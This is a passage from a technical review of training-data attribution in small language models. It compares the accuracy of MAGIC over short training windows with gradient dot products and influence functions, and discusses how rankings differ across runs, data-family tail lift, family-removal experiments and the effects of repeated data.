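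Schioppa and colleagues had argued in 2023 that influence estimates hold only for a limited number of steps. They noted that the derivative can grow faster than TracIn's formula suggests. That formula omits the update matrices, so with a constant learning rate its total grows only roughly in proportion to the length of the run. The loss of accuracy they measured in BERT also appeared in an image classifier, where the correlation started lower and declined steadily. But they computed their scores at the starting checkpoint, so the scores could have failed only because they were out of date. The experiments by Lee and colleagues remove this ambiguity, because MAGIC differentiates through the same training steps whose outcome it predicts.

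The exact derivative may not always fail on long runs from scratch. Chen and colleagues also trained their image classifier from random parameters, yet the exact derivative reached an LDS of 0.91, possibly because their procedure was smoother. However, smoothness may come at the expense of fast learning. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that at the learning rate where networks learned fastest, nearly all starting points were sensitive to small perturbations.

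### Attribution over short windows

Since the full run failed, Lee and colleagues scored short stretches of training, which they call windows. Each window starts from one of four checkpoints of the 152M model, which cover the period in which the model learns to solve the test problems. They trained the model from that checkpoint for 100 more steps on 25,600 blocks it had not yet seen, with 512 per step. They then retrained from the same checkpoint 48 times, each time leaving out a random 1% of these blocks.

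| Problems solved at the start | Loss after the window | Typical change in loss when 1% is removed | Median LDS over eight queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.342 | 0.00027 | 0.991 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.101 | 0.00023 | 0.863 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.0067 | 0.000077 | 0.992 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.00055 | 0.0000061 | 0.991 |

The scores were accurate even before the model could solve any problems, because the loss on the correct answers was already falling. They were least accurate when the skill first appeared, where the LDS for individual queries ranged from 0.78 to 0.96. This is possibly because the model's behaviour changes especially fast at that point, but four windows from one run are too few to establish this.

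These results are very good, but the effects are tiny. In the first window, removing 256 blocks typically changed the loss by less than a tenth of a percent. In the last two windows, the change was about 1% of an already very low loss. A linear prediction should be most accurate for changes this small.

The 86M model shows how quickly accuracy can fall as windows get longer.

| Blocks per step | Steps | LDS |
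|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| 256 | 100 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 256 | 200 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 400 | −0.08 |
| 128 | 100 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 200 | 0.08 |

(The step count in the last row assumes that the window used as many blocks in total as the ones with 128 and 512 per step.)

Lee and colleagues warn that batch size and window length are confounded here, because smaller batches take more steps to get through the same data. They did not run the 86M model with 512 blocks per step for 100 steps, which would have helped to separate the two. Length seems to me the simpler explanation, because every window of up to 100 steps worked at least moderately well and every longer one failed. The window with 128 blocks per step also did better than one of the windows of the same length with 256. Larger batches may still help. EleutherAI's *MAGIC Attribution*, the documentation for the Bergson library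 that Lee and colleagues used, recommends them to make training smoother, and Kwok and colleagues found that they make training more stable.

For comparison, Lee and colleagues scored each block by the dot product of its gradient with the query's gradient at the window's first checkpoint. On six windows, these scores had an LDS between −0.08 and 0.21, while MAGIC's had an LDS between 0.57 and 0.99 on the same retrained models. The dot products poorly predicted the effect of removing blocks, even though they looked plausible, rating arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful. Top examples that seem relevant are therefore weak evidence that attribution scores are accurate.

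The dot product is a weak baseline, especially with a single checkpoint. Lee and colleagues wanted to include SOURCE, but it was still processing its first segment when it reached a 24-hour time limit. Quirke and colleagues had used 400 retrained models to compare MAGIC with stronger alternatives on GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText. MAGIC's LDS was 0.98, compared with 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for the influence function with EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar, an influence function that uses compressed gradients. The comparison kept the seed fixed, which favours MAGIC over SOURCE.

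### Rankings that hold for only one run

The near-zero correlations between runs mentioned in earlier sections come partly from four 86M windows. These used the same blocks and differed only in batch size, optimizer or the constant in Adam's square root:

| Pair of windows | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Standard and larger batch | 0.09 |
| Standard and different constant | 0.02 |
| Standard and Muon | 0.01 |
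| Larger batch and different constant | −0.01 |
| Larger batch and Muon | 0.01 |
| Muon and different constant | 0.04 |

Changing the random seed had the same effect, with correlations of 0.00 to 0.08. This is probably because blocks from the same family are nearly interchangeable, so the small differences between them depend on when each one appears in training and what else the model has just learned. Noise in the scores is an unlikely explanation, because scores from windows of this kind predicted retraining well within their own run. Even within a single window, the rankings for different queries had correlations of only 0.08 to 0.42.

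The results for families were much more consistent. Lee and colleagues took the 5% of blocks with the most helpful scores and the 5% with the most harmful. In each group, they divided each family's share of the blocks by its share of the whole window, a ratio they call tail lift. In the first 152M window, worked examples had a lift of 2.83 among the most helpful blocks and 2.63 among the most harmful. Primitive facts had lifts of 2.13 and 2.15, and web text only 0.22 and 0.23. The order of the families was broadly similar across seeds, training settings and both model sizes.

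A high lift therefore means that a family's blocks have large effects in both directions, not that the family is helpful overall. Each family's average score was small and changed sign between windows.

### Removing a whole family for eight epochs

To measure what a family contributes overall, Lee and colleagues went back to the checkpoint where the 152M model solved 17 problems. They removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks and trained on the rest for eight epochs, with three seeds for each kind of removal.

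| Blocks removed | Problems solved, average | Difference from random removal | Lift among helpful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 148 | | |
| Worked examples | 0 | −148 | 2.64 |
| Primitive facts | 126 | −22 | 2.14 |
| Code traces | 139 | −9 | 1.39 |
| Verbal procedures | 144 | −4 | 1.21 |
| Web text | 163 | +15 | 0.16 |

The four arithmetic families rank in the same order by lift as by how much removing them hurts the model's test performance. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since two rankings of four items would match by chance one time in 24. The worked examples are the only family in the format of the test. Without them, the model may fail because it has had too little practice with the format, even if it can still do the arithmetic.

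The comparison with random removal also does not control for the share of arithmetic in the data. Removing an arithmetic family lowers that share from 50% to 42.9%, while removing the same number of web blocks raises it to 57.1%. The rise came with 15 more solved problems, so a similar fall could by itself reduce the number solved by about 15. Removing code traces or verbal procedures reduced it by less, which suggests that these families were no more useful than other arithmetic.

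The experiment also shows that a large removal can fall far outside the range where a linear prediction is accurate. MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a family by adding up the scores of its blocks. For the worked examples, these scores largely cancelled out, yet removing those examples stopped the model from learning the task. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the scores predict the loss over 100 steps, while the deletion runs lasted eight epochs and were measured by the number of problems solved. Still, someone who read only the summed scores could easily conclude that the worked examples hardly mattered.

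### Repeated blocks and repeated content

Each window uses new blocks but makes two passes through them, so every block occurs twice, about 50 steps apart on average. Bergson produces one score per training document, which covers both occurrences. The high LDS therefore shows that a single derivative can predict the effect of leaving out both occurrences of a block when they fall within 100 steps. It provides little evidence about examples that recur over dozens of epochs, with thousands of steps between the first occurrence and the last.

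If the model had also trained on a block before the window, the score would leave out those earlier occurrences. The retraining test wouldn't reveal this, because it starts from the same checkpoint, which already includes their effects.

Training before a window can matter a great deal. Lee and colleagues pretrained one 86M model on web text and another on code, neither with any arithmetic, and then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model pretrained on web text solved 26 problems, and the one pretrained on code solved 130. Attribution over windows within the arithmetic training had an LDS above 0.99 for both models, but it could not trace any of this difference to the pretraining data that caused it.

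Earlier exposure also changes the scores. Some of the 86M windows started from fully trained models that had already seen every arithmetic block in the window but none of the web text. In those windows, web text made up a larger share of the most helpful blocks than usual, and worked examples made up a smaller share. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the web text being new to the models when the arithmetic was not. Their explanation is consistent with how an example's gradient generally shrinks as the model learns to fit it.

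The arithmetic problems themselves recurred even in the single-pass runs. Each one appeared about four or five times, in different blocks with separate scores. In a side experiment, Lee and colleagues kept the amount of text constant but drew it from fewer distinct problems:

| Distinct problems | Average uses of each | Loss on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | about 7 | 2.47 |
| 200 | about 48 | 2.66 |
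| 50 | about 173 | 2.76 |

As repetition increased, the attribution scores became larger and agreed less between runs. This is the study's most direct evidence on heavily repeated data. The study reports no retraining test for these scores, so the lower agreement may mean that the scores became less accurate or that the true effects came to depend more on the particular run.
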